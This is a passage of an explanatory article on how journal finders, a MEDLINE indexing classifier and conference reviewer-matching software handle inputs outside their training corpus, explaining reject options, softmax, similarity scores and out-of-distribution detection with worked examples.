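# "No suitable match": how classification and recommendation tools detect inputs outside their training corpus

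## What is an out-of-scope input, and why does a matching tool answer it anyway?

A matching tool takes a user's input, such as a manuscript, a photograph or a question, and returns the entries from a fixed list that fit it best. Some publishers offer tools that suggest a journal for a paper, conferences use them to find reviewers for submissions, and phone apps identify plants and birds. Each tool relies on a set of past examples, which can't cover everything. An out-of-scope input is of a kind that those examples don't cover. A tool that can detect such an input can report that it has no suitable match. Without that ability, it makes a suggestion anyway, and the suggestion usually looks like any other.

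Suppose a historian has written an article about inheritance disputes in thirteenth-century manorial courts and pastes the abstract into a tool that suggests biomedical journals. (JANE, the Journal/Author Name Estimator, is one such tool.) None of the tool's records deal with medieval law, but "inheritance" is a common word in genetics, and "widow", "birth" and "custody" turn up in public health papers, so some records will resemble the abstract more than others. The tool sorts the records by resemblance and returns a list of journals with, say, a genetics journal at the top. The historian would dismiss the list, but an author whose paper is closer to medicine might well submit to one of the journals.

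A few terms make it easier to explain what went wrong. The *corpus* is the set of documents, images or records that the tool searches or was trained on, which here means biomedical articles. The *catalogue* is the fixed set of answers the tool can give, here a list of journals. Many tools convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, with similar texts getting similar lists. The tool then computes a *score*, a number that measures how well the input fits either a candidate answer or the corpus as a whole. Much of the trouble comes from confusing these two measures. A *refusal* is a reply of "no suitable match", and the *threshold* is the score at which the tool switches from answering to refusing.

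A tool with a threshold can make two kinds of error. In a *false refusal*, it rejects an input it could have served, such as a kidney-transplant trial with an oddly worded abstract. In a *false acceptance*, it makes a suggestion for an out-of-scope input, as happened to the historian. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error generally increases the other.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of tools that can decline to answer, write such a tool as two functions. A predictor *h* produces an answer for every input *x*. A rejector *r* decides whether that answer goes out:

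m(x) = h(x) if r(x) > 0, and ∅ (a refusal) otherwise.

Without *r*, the tool answers every input. Hendrickx and colleagues describe always returning a prediction as both the key function of a trained model and a drawback.

### Three things that "no suitable match" can mean

Even when a tool does refuse, the message is ambiguous. The same few words can stand for any of these:

1. The input lies outside the corpus. This is the medieval-law manuscript.
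2. The input lies well inside the corpus, but the catalogue holds no good answer. Imagine a publisher whose tool searches millions of articles from all of medicine but can suggest only the publisher's own forty journals, none of which takes dental radiology. The tool can place a dental radiology paper precisely among its neighbours and still have nowhere to send it.
3. Several answers fit about equally well and the tool cannot choose. A paper on diabetes in pregnancy may suit a journal of obstetrics and a journal of endocrinology.

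Each of these authors needs something different. The historian needs another tool. The dental radiologist needs another publisher but could still use the list of similar articles. The diabetes researcher only needs to see the shortlist of two that the tool did not show.

Hendrickx and colleagues have terms for two of these situations. They use *novelty rejection* when an input is too unlike the training data, and *ambiguity rejection* when it falls in a region where the model cannot recover the right answer, for instance because two classes overlap there. More training data does not always resolve ambiguity, because the abstract itself may lack the detail needed to tell obstetrics from endocrinology.

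The gap in the catalogue has no such standard name, probably because it hardly arises in textbook classification, where the catalogue is the set of labels in the training data. An input with no right answer is then also of a kind absent from that data. But when a tool searches a large corpus and answers from a shorter list, an input can resemble material in the corpus and still have no right answer on the list.

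*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a tie from a bad fit using conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose a tool must match a manuscript to journal A or B. The method first assumes that the manuscript belongs to A and computes how strange it would look there compared with past examples. The p-value is the share of examples that look at least as strange as the manuscript. The method then repeats this for B and keeps every journal whose p-value exceeds a level fixed in advance, such as 5%. If the p-values are 40% and 30%, both journals stay in the set and the tool has a tie. If they are 2% and 1%, the set is empty, which indicates a bad fit.

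Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat both outcomes as rejections but give them separate symbols, one for ambiguity (the full set) and one for novelty (the empty set). This distinction is more informative than a bare "no suitable match". But the dental radiology paper would also produce an empty set, since it fits none of the forty journals, and an empty set doesn't show whether the corpus lacked similar papers or the catalogue lacked a suitable journal.

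The rejector's position also affects what it can detect. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish a rejector that filters inputs before they reach the predictor from one that uses the predictor's output. Developers typically use the filter only to detect novelty, because it can only compare the input with the training set. Detecting a tie requires the predictor's scores for the competing answers.

### Near and far, subject and style

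Some out-of-scope inputs are much harder to detect than others. *Far* inputs are plainly unrelated to the corpus, while *near* inputs resemble it but belong to a subject it doesn't cover. For a biomedical corpus, text about manorial courts is far. An article on how English judges assess hospital negligence is near, because it belongs in a law journal but uses terms that occur throughout the corpus, such as "patient", "consent", "surgery" and "standard of care".

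Researchers usually study the difference between far and near cases with images. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives an example of a far case in which a tool trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, receives colour photographs of objects from CIFAR-10. In a near case, a tool trained on CIFAR-10 receives photographs from CIFAR-100, which are similar in style but belong to other classes. Existing methods tend to do worse on the near case. The paper adds an "adjacent" case in which the overlap is as large as it can be, such as the same face with a different expression, and warns that good results on the usual near and far tests offer little assurance there.

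Distance is always measured from a particular corpus. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines near and far relative to a given training set. The same negligence article is a near out-of-scope input for a biomedical matcher and an ordinary input for a matcher of law journals.

An input can be unfamiliar in its subject, or only in its style or quality. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a tool that has learned to tell dogs from cats. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background looks unlike the dogs in the training photographs, but "dog" is still the right answer. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same. A fox may look quite like a dog, but no answer in the tool's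 catalogue is right. This is *semantic shift*, the arrival of classes that the training data lacked. The model then "has no hope of reaching a correct label", as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) puts it.

A journal matcher should answer when given a malaria trial whose abstract was poorly machine-translated or still contains line numbers and a page header. It should refuse the negligence article, because the subject itself is unfamiliar. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, likewise counts an input with a new style but a known class as in scope, since the classifier should be able to handle it. Tamang and colleagues count both new styles and new classes as out-of-distribution (OOD), the research term for out-of-scope, so the malaria abstract would be out of scope under their definition.

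This distinction matters because scores don't respond to subject alone. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, ran tests of both kinds on text. In one set, they trained classifiers to name a document's subject, held some subjects back from training, and checked whether documents on those subjects got lower scores. They measured this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar document scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. The AUROC was 95% with 12 of 52 news subjects held back, but only 75% with 5 of 20 internet discussion groups held back.

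Another test kept the task the same but changed the writing style. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program on the *Wall Street Journal* to label words by part of speech, then gave it tweets and weblogs. The measure was 80% for tweets and 61% for weblogs, and they attributed the difference to weblogs being closer in style to newswire. Tweets contain nouns and verbs like any other English, so the score fell largely because the writing looked different.

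These models were small by present standards, and their percentages should not be applied to current tools. The mechanism is general, however, and it causes two kinds of error. A tool can wrongly reject a malaria trial because it is written in clumsy prose, and it accepts the negligence article because it has the polished prose of a journal abstract.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish inputs outside a system's intended domain from inputs inside it that the model never learned. A Chinese road sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it, though the model may have failed to learn that sign from only a handful of training images. In journal matching, the equivalent of the rare sign would be a paper on a tropical infection about which the corpus holds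 three articles. The tool's makers meant to cover such a paper and its author can reasonably expect an answer, but a detector that measures only resemblance to the corpus will treat it much as it treats the manorial courts.

### Why the default is to answer

The way matching tools calculate scores can explain why the historian got a suggestion. In three common designs, the calculation does not automatically give a poorly fitting journal a low score.

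Begin with a classifier that has one raw score for each journal. To make the scores readable, the usual last step is a function named *softmax*. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

share of journal i = e^(score i) / sum of e^(score j) over all journals j

If three journals have raw scores of 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, softmax takes their exponentials, 3.32, 1.35 and 0.61, and divides each by the total, 5.28, to get shares of 63%, 26% and 11%. The top journal gets about 63% even if none of the three would consider the paper, because the shares must add up to one and no share is reserved for "none of these". Subtracting ten from every raw score, giving −8.8, −9.7 and −10.5, leaves the shares unchanged. So even if uniformly low raw scores were a sign that nothing fits, the shares would not show it.

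The exponential also turns small gaps between scores into large gaps between shares. Hendrycks and Gimpel blame this for the high top shares that classifiers produce for nonsense inputs. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top share averaged 91%. But they also found that out-of-scope inputs tend to get lower top shares than inputs the classifier gets right, so the top share helps somewhat in comparing inputs, even though it is a poor estimate of the chance that a given answer is correct.

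This can also be described geometrically, with every possible manuscript as a point in a space and similar manuscripts close together. *Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that an ordinary classifier divides the entire space among the classes it has, so any unknown input must fall in some class's region. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a program that learns to separate dogs from birds and frogs with a flat boundary. The program labels everything on the dogs' side "dog", however far away it is, including a raccoon that falls on that side.

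A tool that works by search has no such territories, but it still answers out-of-scope inputs. A *nearest-neighbour* search compares the manuscript with every item in the corpus and returns the *k* most similar ones, where *k* is a number the designer picks. It returns *k* items even when none of them closely resembles the manuscript.

The next step, converting similarities into shares, often makes matters worse. For example, if *k* is 3 and the three articles come from three different journals, the tool divides each article's similarity by the total of all three.

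| | Similarities | Total | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval-law manuscript | 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.30 | 40%, 33%, 27% |
| Kidney-transplant manuscript | 0.72, 0.60, 0.48 | 1.80 | 40%, 33%, 27% |

The user sees identical percentages for both papers, although the kidney paper has close neighbours and the law paper has none. The raw similarities averaged 0.60 for the kidney paper and 0.10 for the law paper, but the division removed this difference.

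In *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, a survey of these methods, Dalitz (2009) points out that shares that must add up to one leave no room for unknown classes. Some of the formulas Dalitz reviews weight each neighbour by its closeness but still give 100% whenever all *k* neighbours belong to the same class. If the historian's three nearest articles all came from one genetics journal, that journal would score 100%, however far away they were. Dalitz's remedy is to keep the absolute distance, in the simplest case the average distance to the *k* neighbours, and set a separate threshold for it.

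Other tools are trained to rank journals. A typical training step takes a published article, the journal it appeared in and another journal, and adjusts the model so that the first journal scores higher. A common penalty is log(1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* is the first journal's score and *b* is the second's. The penalty depends only on the difference *a − b*, so scores of 5 and 3 incur the same penalty, 0.127, as scores of −5 and −7. This training teaches the model which journal should come first, but not how high a score must be for a journal to be a suitable match. The training data also contain no examples for which the right answer is "nowhere", because every published article appeared in some journal.

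Some methods have this weakness to a lesser degree. If a designer trains the tool on yes-or-no judgements of whether a particular manuscript suits a particular journal, the level of the score is meaningful. But this holds only for pairs like those in the training data, and the historian's manuscript is not like them.

Dalitz argues that a "none of these" class cannot simply be added to the catalogue and trained like the others, because nobody can estimate from training data what unknown inputs look like. If a designer labels manuscripts on law, poetry and bridge-building as "none", the model will learn to reject those subjects, but nobody can predict whether it will reject musicology. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), a survey of systems that must cope with new classes, also considers such a "garbage class" insufficient. It says the same of refusing whenever the model is uncertain, because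 a learning system may not be uncertain about unknown inputs. The noise that scored 91% is an example of such an input.

### How the problem got its names

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is older than most of the tools that need it. C. K. Chow wrote about it in 1957 and developed the theory in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), with a rule that declines when the most probable class is not probable enough. Martin Hellman brought the reject option to nearest-neighbour classifiers, also in 1970, though Dalitz notes that he did not suggest where to set the threshold. Chow assumed that the designer knows all the classes and their probabilities in advance. Under that assumption, the only reason to decline is uncertainty among known classes, and an input that belongs to none of them, like the historian's manuscript, cannot occur. Dubuisson and Masson addressed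 such inputs in 1993 with what they called the *distance reject*, which declines an input too far from all the training examples to belong to any of their classes.

Scheirer and colleagues gave the wider problem its formal statement in 2013. In *closed-set* recognition every class that can turn up is known at training time; in *open-set* recognition unknown classes can arrive at any moment, and returning the most likely class is not enough. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

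openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Here the target classes are those the tool should recognise, and the testing classes are all those it receives. If a matcher is trained on 50 fields, should recognise those 50 and receives nothing else, its openness is zero. If it receives manuscripts from 150 fields, openness is 29%, and at 5,000 fields it is 86%. A web form where anyone can paste any text is towards the upper end.

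Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Earlier work on detecting anomalies had often relied on poor or proprietary data. They showed that researchers could instead train on one public dataset and use another as the source of out-of-distribution inputs. Much of the field still tests its methods this way, and the choice of the second dataset largely determines how hard the test is.

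Usage has since become more varied. Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" as an umbrella term that also covers open-set recognition and the detection of outliers, novelties and anomalies, whereas *COOkeD* reserves it for new classes. A detector may score well under the broad definition because it catches blurred photographs and random noise, which are not much like an article on hospital negligence.

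## What do journal-matching tools do with a manuscript they do not cover?

An author who submits to the wrong journal can lose weeks. *Manuscript Matcher* (Rollins, McCusker and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which journals took 41 days on average to reach a first decision, and surveys in which editors named poor fit with the journal's scope as the main reason for rejection. The historian from the last section could lose this time by following a tool's recommendation to submit an article on manorial courts to a genetics journal.

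Two tools are publicly described in enough detail to predict roughly what they would do with that article. JANE would almost certainly suggest a journal. Manuscript Matcher, from the data company Clarivate, could decline to answer, at least in 2017, but its published results can't show whether it declined the right manuscripts.

### JANE and its fifty articles

JANE searches PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's public database of biomedical articles. Schuemie and Kors (2008), in *Jane*, presented it as a way to find journals and experts that have published articles similar to a sample text. The original index held 4,171,368 articles from 4,513 journals, according to a forum answer that quotes their paper (*Are Jane Based On E-Utilities?*). Curry (2019), in *Journal/Author Name Estimator (JANE)*, writes that the tool covers only the past ten years and leaves out editorials, comments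 and other items that are not original research.

Foust, in *Have You Met JANE (Journal/Author Name Estimator)?*, sets out the calculation, partly in the words of JANE's own website:

1. JANE finds the 50 articles most similar to the user's text, using a free search engine named Lucene.
2. It computes a similarity score for each of the 50.
3. It adds up the scores of all the articles from the same journal. The sum is that journal's confidence score.
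4. It ranks the journals by confidence.

The third step adds up the similarity scores of each journal's articles, so a journal's total depends on both how close its matches are and how many it has. Suppose one journal published six of the 50 articles, each with a similarity of 0.1, and another published one with a similarity of 0.5. The first journal gets 0.6 and ranks higher, although none of its articles is much like the manuscript. All 50 matches for the manorial courts manuscript would be distant, and a journal could top the list just by publishing many papers that mention widows and custody.

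A raw sum would tend to be low for such a manuscript, but it is less clear whether users see anything like a raw sum. Foust describes no further step, but an early test suggests there is one. Zivkovic (2008), a scientist who blogged about JANE, pasted in the abstract of one of his own published papers. JANE gave the correct journal 100% confidence and each of the four co-authors 25%. Addition alone can't explain those figures, because the paper's own record would add the same similarity to its journal and to each author, and all five would score the same. The figures would make sense if JANE divided each journal's sum by the total for all journals, and each author's sum by the total for all authors. If the paper's own record far outweighed the other 49, its journal would then have nearly all of the journals' total, and each author would have about a quarter of the authors' total.

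JANE might instead measure similarity on a fixed scale, with a perfect copy at 100%, and split an article's score among its authors. A low percentage would then mean a poor fit. But anyone who pasted in a published abstract should also see its journal at or near 100%, and a reader who tried this and commented under Zivkovic's post got the right journal with fairly low confidence. This is weak evidence, because that reader's paper may have been missing from the index. Division still seems the more likely explanation, and it has the defect that gave the kidney-transplant and medieval-law manuscripts identical percentages.

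Low percentages could hint that a tool does not cover a manuscript, but a manuscript it does cover could get them too. Mount Sinai's library guide describes lists of up to 50 journals, and if 50 weak matches came from 50 different journals, each would get about 2%. An ordinary paper on fatigue after surgery might have its closest matches scattered over 40 journals, and its percentages would be nearly as low.

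Neither Foust nor Curry mentions a minimum score, but the search engine imposes a very weak one. Its index lists the articles that contain each word, so it can retrieve only articles that share at least one word with the text. A page of Georgian might retrieve nothing, but an English article about manorial courts would meet this minimum because it shares hundreds of words with PubMed.

### What happens to text that makes no sense

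To answer this question, someone could submit a few hundred abstracts from law, poetry and engineering, along with some gibberish, and count the suggestions. No formal test of this kind seems to have been published for JANE or its rivals, and the closest evidence is anecdotal.

Zivkovic passes on a 2008 rumour that pasting non-scientific text into JANE always returns *Harvard Business Review*. This is plausible because a business magazine is probably closer to everyday English than almost anything else in a medical database. If so, the match depends mostly on the text's style and little on its subject.

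Zivkovic also entered a jumble of terms that often occur in the journal *PLoS ONE*, and *PLoS ONE* came up high on the list. He counted this as a success, which it was for a search engine. A tool that could reject inputs should have rejected the jumble because it wasn't a manuscript, but JANE had no way to do so. Curry describes a privacy option that alphabetizes the words of an abstract before sending them, and quotes Schuemie's assurance that this doesn't affect JANE's performance. If an abstract and an alphabetical list of its words get the same results, the tool cannot detect that a text is nonsense.

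Even if a tool refuses manuscripts when the best of the 50 articles has a low similarity, it can miss some that it doesn't cover, because an unrelated article can score high on a shared word. Gaffney and Townsend (2022) describe *Jot*, a free program that sends a manuscript's title and abstract to JANE and displays the similarity of each article JANE returns. When they ran Jot on their own paper about it, two of the three highest similarity scores came from articles that used "JOT" as an abbreviation for the *Journal of Orthopaedic Trauma*.

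This happens because the search engine gives more weight to words that are rare across PubMed, which is sensible for the name of an enzyme. But an out-of-scope manuscript is full of such words, and any of them may appear in PubMed with an unrelated meaning. The historian's article might discuss the "heriot", a death duty on manorial tenants. If an abstract mentions Heriot-Watt University, that one word could raise its similarity to the article substantially, and the manuscript would then pass a minimum-similarity threshold.

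Jot also computes a "prospect" for each journal, a rough and relative guide to the chance of acceptance. It amounts to

prospect = (C + A + T) / (C + A + T + wI)

where *C* is the number of times the manuscript cites the journal, *A* and *T* are the numbers of matching articles for the abstract and the title, *I* is a measure of the journal's impact and *w* is a weight. With *w* at 1, a journal with one accidental match and an impact of 0.2 has a prospect of 1/1.2, or 83%. A journal with four good matches and an impact of 2 has a prospect of 4/6, or 67%. The formula counts matches without regard to how close they are, so a high prospect is no sign that the manuscript is in scope. For Gaffney and Townsend's own paper, only nine journals had more than one match or citation. They advise users to read the matched articles before trusting a suggestion.

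Users can also misread a bad set of matches. Another reader of Zivkovic's post gave JANE the title and abstract of the paper that introduced JANE. *Bioinformatics*, which had published the paper, didn't appear in the top 15. The reader concluded that JANE fails on original papers, and that a lack of similar articles is therefore a sign of originality. It may be, but it could equally mean that the corpus holds little on the subject, as with the article on manorial courts.

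More recent advice still relies on the author to check the results. Manusights, a commercial site on manuscript preparation, advises JANE users to inspect the similar articles as well as the journal names, and to check each journal's scope. Its checklist is based on sources it consulted in September 2026.

### Manuscript Matcher and its minimum confidence

Manuscript Matcher became available in February 2015 as part of EndNote, a program for managing references. Its corpus was much wider than JANE's. Rollins and colleagues reported two years later that it held more than 10 million records from 8,500 journals in the sciences, medicine and the humanities, so the historian's article might well have been in scope. But the developers deliberately left out journals that publish infrequently or have a very low impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles). The tool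 therefore could not have suggested a small annual journal, even if that was the manuscript's natural outlet.

The tool ran two models and averaged their confidence scores for each journal. One was a *support vector machine*, which learns boundaries that separate one journal's papers from those of others. The other was a nearest-neighbour model, which looked for similar published papers. Both learned from past papers and the journals in which they had appeared.

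Averaging the two models' scores hides disagreement between them, which can be a sign that a manuscript is out of scope. If the support vector machine gives a journal 0.9 and the nearest-neighbour model gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had given it 0.5. An out-of-scope manuscript might produce the first pair of scores because it can fall far on the journal's side of the support vector machine's boundary with no published paper near it. Averaging does limit the error, since a high score from the support vector machine can't put a journal at the top of the list by itself.

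Rollins and colleagues write that Manuscript Matcher made no recommendations for some combinations of title, abstract and citations because they did not reach the minimum confidence. They don't give the minimum, explain how they chose it or report how many submissions fell below it. Otherwise, the tool showed between two and ten journals, because users had preferred that range in early testing. It's unclear what happened if only one journal reached the minimum.

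The reason for a refusal would also have been hard to guess. The subject might have been unfamiliar, a journal might have been missing from the catalogue, or the models might have spread their confidence among many suitable journals so that none stood out.

Rollins and colleagues report user feedback on the tool's suggestions. The question "Was this helpful?" appeared next to each suggested journal. Between February 2015 and September 2016, 2,770 of nearly 50,000 users responded, giving feedback on 1,800 recommended journals, and 64% of the responses were positive. Users added comments to 44.5% of the negative responses, compared with 24.5% of the positive ones. The most common word in the negative comments was "nothing", which occurred 29 times, followed by words such as "match", "study", "related" and "field". Some of these users may have been complaining that a suggestion had nothing to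 do with their research, which would make it a false acceptance, but the word counts alone can't confirm this.

None of it can validate the refusals, because the question appeared only beside a suggestion:

| | Tool suggests journals | Tool refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscript it could serve | User can rate the suggestion | False refusal, no rating |
| Manuscript it could not serve | False acceptance, user can rate it | Correct refusal, no rating |

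The whole right-hand column is missing. If the tool had wrongly refused thousands of good manuscripts, the 64% would not have shown it.

A tool can raise its satisfaction rate by refusing more authors. For example, it might answer 90 out of 100 authors and please 60 of them, a rate of 67%. If Clarivate then raised the minimum for giving an answer, so that the tool answered only 60 authors and pleased 48, the rate would rise to 80%. But 12 authors who would have liked their suggestions would get none.

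The feedback in the left-hand column also has problems. Only about one user in eighteen responded, and Rollins and colleagues warn that this introduces bias. They also point out that users may answer "no" to an accurate suggestion, for example to complain that they have already published in that journal. Submissions that included citations got 52.9% positive responses, against 66.3% for those without, although internal tests had found that citations improved the recommendations. Rollins and colleagues suspect that users who had made the effort to supply references were more annoyed by a poor result. If that's right, the feedback partly reflects users' effort and expectations.

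### Publishers' finders and missing names

According to Gaffney and Townsend, the journal finders from Elsevier, Springer, Wiley and IEEE each evaluate only their own publisher's journals. B!SON, a free German service, suggests only open-access journals.

Gaps in the catalogue, the dental radiologist's problem, are therefore common. An empty list from a publisher's finder means at most that this publisher has no suitable journal, and another publisher may have several. A full list is no more conclusive, since the finder ranks only the publisher's own journals and the best of them may still be a poor choice. Rollins and colleagues, and Gaffney and Townsend, looked at these finders as competitors to their own tools, but neither group reports what a user sees when no journal fits.

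A journal tool can also find nothing because someone searched for a journal by name and the name isn't on its list. This is a *lookup*, which compares the typed name with those on the list and is reliable apart from misspellings and changes of title. Detecting an unfamiliar manuscript requires an estimate. The tool compares a score with a threshold, and it can either flag a manuscript it covers or miss one it doesn't. Both cases may produce the same message, so it's easy to assume that the estimate is as reliable as the lookup.

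JANE shows tags, which come from lists, next to a confidence score, which estimates how well a journal matches the manuscript. According to JANE's home page, the tags mark journals that the National Library of Medicine currently indexes and those that the Directory of Open Access Journals has approved. They are meant to help authors avoid predatory journals, which can get into PubMed. If JANE offered the historian a respectable genetics journal, its green tag would be correct whether or not the journal suited the manuscript. Curry writes that JANE's results are in scope because they come from PubMed. That is a fair description of the journals, but it helps only authors whose manuscripts are biomedical.

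### A classifier that learned from rejections

Journal matchers learn from published papers, so their training data contains no examples of papers without a journal. During early development, the makers of Manuscript Matcher tried to predict the chance of acceptance from records of which manuscripts journals had accepted and rejected, but the results were inconclusive. The National Library of Medicine has better data for the narrower question of whether an article is in scope, because its staff have spent years recording which articles they turned down.

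The library maintains MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles that specialists index by hand. It indexes most MEDLINE journals from cover to cover. *A High Recall Classifier for Selecting Articles for MEDLINE Indexing*, by Rae, Savery and colleagues, explains that for about 200 others, typically multidisciplinary titles, an indexer decides which articles are biomedical. Some of these selectively indexed journals cover law, so an indexer might have to decide on an article about how judges assess hospital negligence. Between 2000 and 2017, the yearly number of articles from selectively indexed journals grew from about 13,000 to 78,000, while the share that indexers selected fell from about 90% to 25%.

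Rejected articles stay in PubMed under a separate status. This gave Rae and colleagues 1.5 million training articles, each with a human decision attached. It also means that PubMed extends beyond biomedicine, so a tool such as JANE may search some chemistry and physics papers.

Their system has two parts. The first averages the outputs of four standard classifiers, which use the words in the title, abstract and authors' affiliations. The second is a *convolutional neural network*, which learns to detect telling words and phrases anywhere in a text. It also uses the journal, the year of publication and the year of indexing. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the article is in scope. This number can be low when an article is out of scope because it doesn't have to add up to a fixed total with competing scores.

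The system multiplies the scores from its two parts, so a very low score from either one makes the result low. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, whereas averaging them, as Manuscript Matcher does, would give 0.5. The product is hard to interpret as a probability (two scores of 0.5 give 0.25), but the library only needs it to rank the articles and choose a cutoff.

The indexers wanted that threshold low because they didn't want to lose in-scope articles. After discussion with them, Rae and colleagues aimed for a *recall*, the share of in-scope articles that the system keeps, of about 99.5%. They chose the threshold on one set of articles from 2018 and tested it on another set of 29,833. Recall was 99.4%, and *precision*, the share of kept articles that were in scope, was 38.0%.

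Of 1,000 articles like those in the test, about 180 are in scope. The system keeps 179 of these, but it also keeps roughly 290 out-of-scope articles, more than a third of those it should reject. It discards the other 530 or so. The library can accept the extra articles because indexers read everything the system keeps. Rae and colleagues estimate that the system saves indexers from reading 54% of the articles, or about 40,000 a year.

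In a follow-up study, *Evaluation of Biomedical Citation Selector*, Savery, Huston and colleagues checked 4,763 chemistry articles that the system had confidently called out of scope. They chose chemistry because the system was weaker there. Two reviewers read each title and abstract and disagreed with the system on 151 articles, which gave it an accuracy of 96.8%. Of those articles, 147 were comments, corrections and similar items, which always count as in scope under the library's rules. Savery and colleagues planned to handle these with a rule that amounts to a lookup, and excluded them from the count, which left four errors and an accuracy of 99.9%.

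The system was correct in 99.9% of its refusals. That is easier to achieve than it sounds, because when more than four-fifths of the incoming articles are out of scope, even a mediocre system will get most refusals right. The 99.4% recall is the more demanding result, because it measures how the system handled the in-scope articles.

This success doesn't transfer easily to a journal finder. The library can largely predict what its rejects will look like, because its articles come from a known list of journals and next year's rejects will mostly resemble last year's. A journal finder's web form accepts any text, so nobody can predict what unknown inputs will look like, which was the earlier objection to a "none of these" class.

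The library's indexers had selected 64% of the training articles but only 18% of those from 2018, and Rae and colleagues think stricter selection criteria were probably the main reason. The same article might be in scope in 2005 and out of scope in 2018. No measure of resemblance can detect that change, so the neural network needs the years as inputs. Performance was also better for general science and law than for chemistry and biotechnology, which together made up more than two-thirds of the 2018 articles.

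### Scope checks for a single journal

Editors face the same decision for one journal at a time. Ghosal, Dey and colleagues try to help them identify submissions outside the journal's scope in *A multiview clustering approach to identify out-of-scope submissions in peer review*. Their clustering method groups papers by similarity, comparing them from several angles at once. *Is the paper within scope?* (2019), a related study using Elsevier data, analyzes full texts and bibliographies.

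*Automated scholarly paper review* (2021), a survey of software for peer review, describes this line of work and mentions a further model by Ghosal's group that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a manuscript matches a journal. Such a model can return a "no" without identifying a better journal. If every journal had one, the historian could in principle get a "no" from every one, a result that a ranked list can't produce.

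The survey also proposes using journal recommenders to check scope, and gives as an example a 2018 system that ends in softmax regression. Such a system could help an editor notice that a submission looks more like another journal's papers. It would be poor at detecting that a submission suits no journal, because softmax always divides a total probability of 100% among the journals it covers.

According to the survey, Ghosal's group found in 2020 that titles and author profiles were especially helpful in judging whether a manuscript and a journal match. Author profiles are a reasonable clue because people tend to keep writing about the same subjects. But they are misleading when a historian who has written a sound paper on the history of surgery wants to publish in a medical journal for the first time. Rollins and colleagues include established researchers who want to publish outside their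 own discipline among Manuscript Matcher's intended users, and a scope check that relies on author profiles would be most likely to reject their manuscripts.

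## What do reviewer-matching systems do when nobody in the pool is an expert?

A large conference has to find reviewers for every paper it considers and can't do this by hand. AAAI 2021, an artificial intelligence conference, received over 9,000 submissions and had roughly three months to notify authors, according to *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022). Such conferences use software that estimates how well each reviewer's expertise fits each paper, then assigns papers to maximize the total of these estimates across the chosen pairs.

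If nobody in the pool is an expert on a paper, the standard software still assigns it to somebody. Suppose a small workshop on medical imaging receives a paper about who is legally liable when diagnostic software misses a tumour. The reviewers know tumours and software well, so their match scores may be fairly high even if none of them could check the legal argument. The paper is a near out-of-scope input, like the article on hospital negligence. Here the corpus is the reviewers' publications, and the catalogue is the reviewers.

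### How the software estimates expertise

The usual name for the estimate is an *affinity score*. The Toronto Paper Matching System, which Charlin and Zemel described in 2013, computes it largely from words. Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, describe it as widely used by leading conferences. It builds a profile of each reviewer from the reviewer's own papers and compares the profile with the submission. In the basic version of this method, each word in a text gets a weight:

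weight = occurrences in the text × log(number of texts / number of texts that contain the word)

In a collection of imaging papers, "liability" gets a high weight because few texts contain it, and "image" gets almost none. The affinity is the cosine of the angle between the submission's list of weights, *p*, and the reviewer's, *r*:

affinity = Σ pᵢrᵢ / (√Σ pᵢ² × √Σ rᵢ²)

The score is 0 if the two texts share no words with nonzero weight, and 1 if their word weights are in the same proportions. As with JANE, a rare word with two meanings can raise the score by accident.

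OpenReview, a platform that runs the reviewing for many machine-learning conferences, now recommends embeddings instead. Its guide *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually* "strongly" suggests combining two models, SPECTER2 and SciNCL, with scores between 0 and 1. OpenReview averages the two models' similarities with equal weight. Both models learn from citations. According to *Paper-reviewer affinity modeling for OpenReview*, the original SPECTER model trained on groups of three papers, such as a paper on tumour detection, a paper it cites, and a more distant paper that appears only in the cited paper's reference list. Training moves the tumour paper's embedding closer to the paper it cites than to the distant one.

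Citations connect papers that share a subject, but they don't show who could judge which part of a paper. The liability paper probably cites several studies of diagnostic software, which would bring it close to the reviewers who wrote them. In *Beyond Paper-to-Paper*, Pan, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity to a reviewer's past papers is often insufficient for this reason. Their system describes papers and reviewers separately by topic, method and application. An imaging specialist might then match the liability paper only on its application.

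Many conferences also let reviewers *bid*, or say which papers they would like to review. OpenReview can take a weighted sum of the affinity and the bid, so the final score reflects both what a reviewer knows and what they want to read.

### Why every paper gets its quota

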